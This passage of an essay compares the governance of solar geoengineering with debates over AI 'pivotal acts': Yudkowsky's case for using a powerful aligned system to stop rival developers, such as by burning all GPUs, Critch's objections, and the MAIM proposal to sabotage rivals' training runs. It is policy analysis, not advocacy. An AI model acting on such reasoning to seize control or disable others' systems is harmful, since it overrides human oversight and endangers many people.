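3. A careful developer that holds back, or that builds only a safe system, therefore gains time but does not remove the danger.
4. An AI system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop the other developers.

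Yudkowsky concludes that a careful developer would have to build a powerful system, align it well enough to trust with one very large task, and use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example of such a task is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run most AI. He offers this as a rough measure of the power required, not as a recommendation.

The argument for emergency cooling resembles the argument for a pivotal act. Both rest on the premises that the ordinary remedy depends on everyone's restraint, that restraint is failing, and that one capable actor could still act in time. Both also rely on that actor to judge when the emergency has arrived. But the aircraft used for cooling would not add noticeably to the warming, whereas anyone planning a pivotal act of this kind must first build the kind of system they fear. A state could also start SAI with a small release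 and stop if something went wrong, but Yudkowsky himself argues that the first attempt with a dangerously capable AI system must succeed, because a serious failure would leave nobody to try again.

### Critch's objections

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that unsafe AI could cause extinction and that later projects would be dangerous if the world let them continue. But he denies that the first developer must therefore shut the others down. He argues that long before the developer could do so, it would have developed other surprising abilities. It could show these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the whole industry.

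He also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. A company with such a plan would need staff willing to attack other people's property, and outsiders would stop cooperating with it. Its employees would begin to distrust one another as some came to doubt the plan. If the company got a powerful system, it would be under pressure to use it before rivals could defend themselves. The rivals, fearing an attack, would race harder and take more risks.

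SAI offers some evidence on this, but only for the part about distrust. Vanuatu and many African governments oppose the technology partly because they fear that somebody else will impose it, even though nobody yet has a fleet to deploy it. So far, that fear has led them to demand a ban, and there is no visible race to deploy first. Racing is more plausible in AI, where being first is worth much more.

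Critch wants somebody to have the means to shut down a runaway AI system. He suggests devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, which would disable computer hardware without explosives, but thinks AI companies should not be planning to build them. Pasztor's advice that Stardust consider giving control of its technology to a philanthropy rests on a similar worry about who should have such tools.

In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) argues that many institutions could bring about the same result in stages. Some states and companies might make the internet much more secure, others might design the pulse devices, and each country might install them on its own territory. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult, but considers this approach safer and more practical than one laboratory's plan because it would change the world piece by piece and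 alarm fewer people.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another commenter pointed out that firing such a device at a suspected AI system in China or Russia would look much like a missile strike. Some defenders of pivotal acts add that a rule against them might make careful developers less likely to cause a disaster without lowering the overall risk, since a careless developer could still cause one later.

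Another reply is that a pivotal act need not be unilateral or violent. Arbital's examples include making people much more intelligent, and its borderline cases include a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (Mayer 2023) says, as a complaint, that people hear the term and imagine an AI takeover. It describes an act with no central controller, in which machine learning researchers become omniscient. If a treaty that ended the danger would count as a pivotal act, Critch objects to only some pivotal acts, and he and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about whether the cooperative ones could work in time.

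Events have given Critch some support. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this pushed the US government to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, roughly the response Critch expected from outsiders. But controlling releases in one country falls far short of stopping every dangerous project, and the year's events have not resolved Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse.

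Anyone who still favoured acting alone would have to trust an estimate that most others had rejected, which is the situation in which the unilateralist's curse causes harm. Saunders, writing about the race to build AI, recommends following principles that would limit the harm if one's own judgment were wrong. For a state considering SAI, a small and slowly growing programme would be one way to do that, but it is much harder to think of a cautious way to destroy everyone's AI chips.

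### Deterrence by sabotage

If a state believed that a rival was about to gain decisive power through AI, it might attack first. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, proposes using this threat as a deterrent. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state would first spy on a rival seeking dominance and covertly interfere with the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks and eventually to strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage would discourage states from seeking dominance, much as the threat of counter-geoengineering might discourage a free driver.

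Critics doubt that the threat would be clear enough to deter anyone. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, argued that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while states can see little of each other's AI progress, might not react in time, and could not be sure that sabotage would work. David Abecassis of MIRI asked for red lines that both sides could observe, drawn early enough to leave time for a response.

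A large fleet's visibility would make SAI easier to deter than an AI training run. But once SAI was masking a lot of warming, an attack on the fleet could cause termination shock, a rapid rebound in warming. Wrecking a training run would cause no such rebound, so a government might find it easier to justify and be more willing to try it.

An agreement would be less dangerous than a standoff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes one that would halt dangerous advances and leave current, safe uses of AI available. A powerful country that refused to join would be as much of a problem as for a non-use agreement on SAI. But very few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so the members could slow an outsider down by cutting off its supply. Nobody could cut off a country's sulfur in the same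 way, and the nearest equivalent for SAI is the small number of companies that can build a suitable jet engine.
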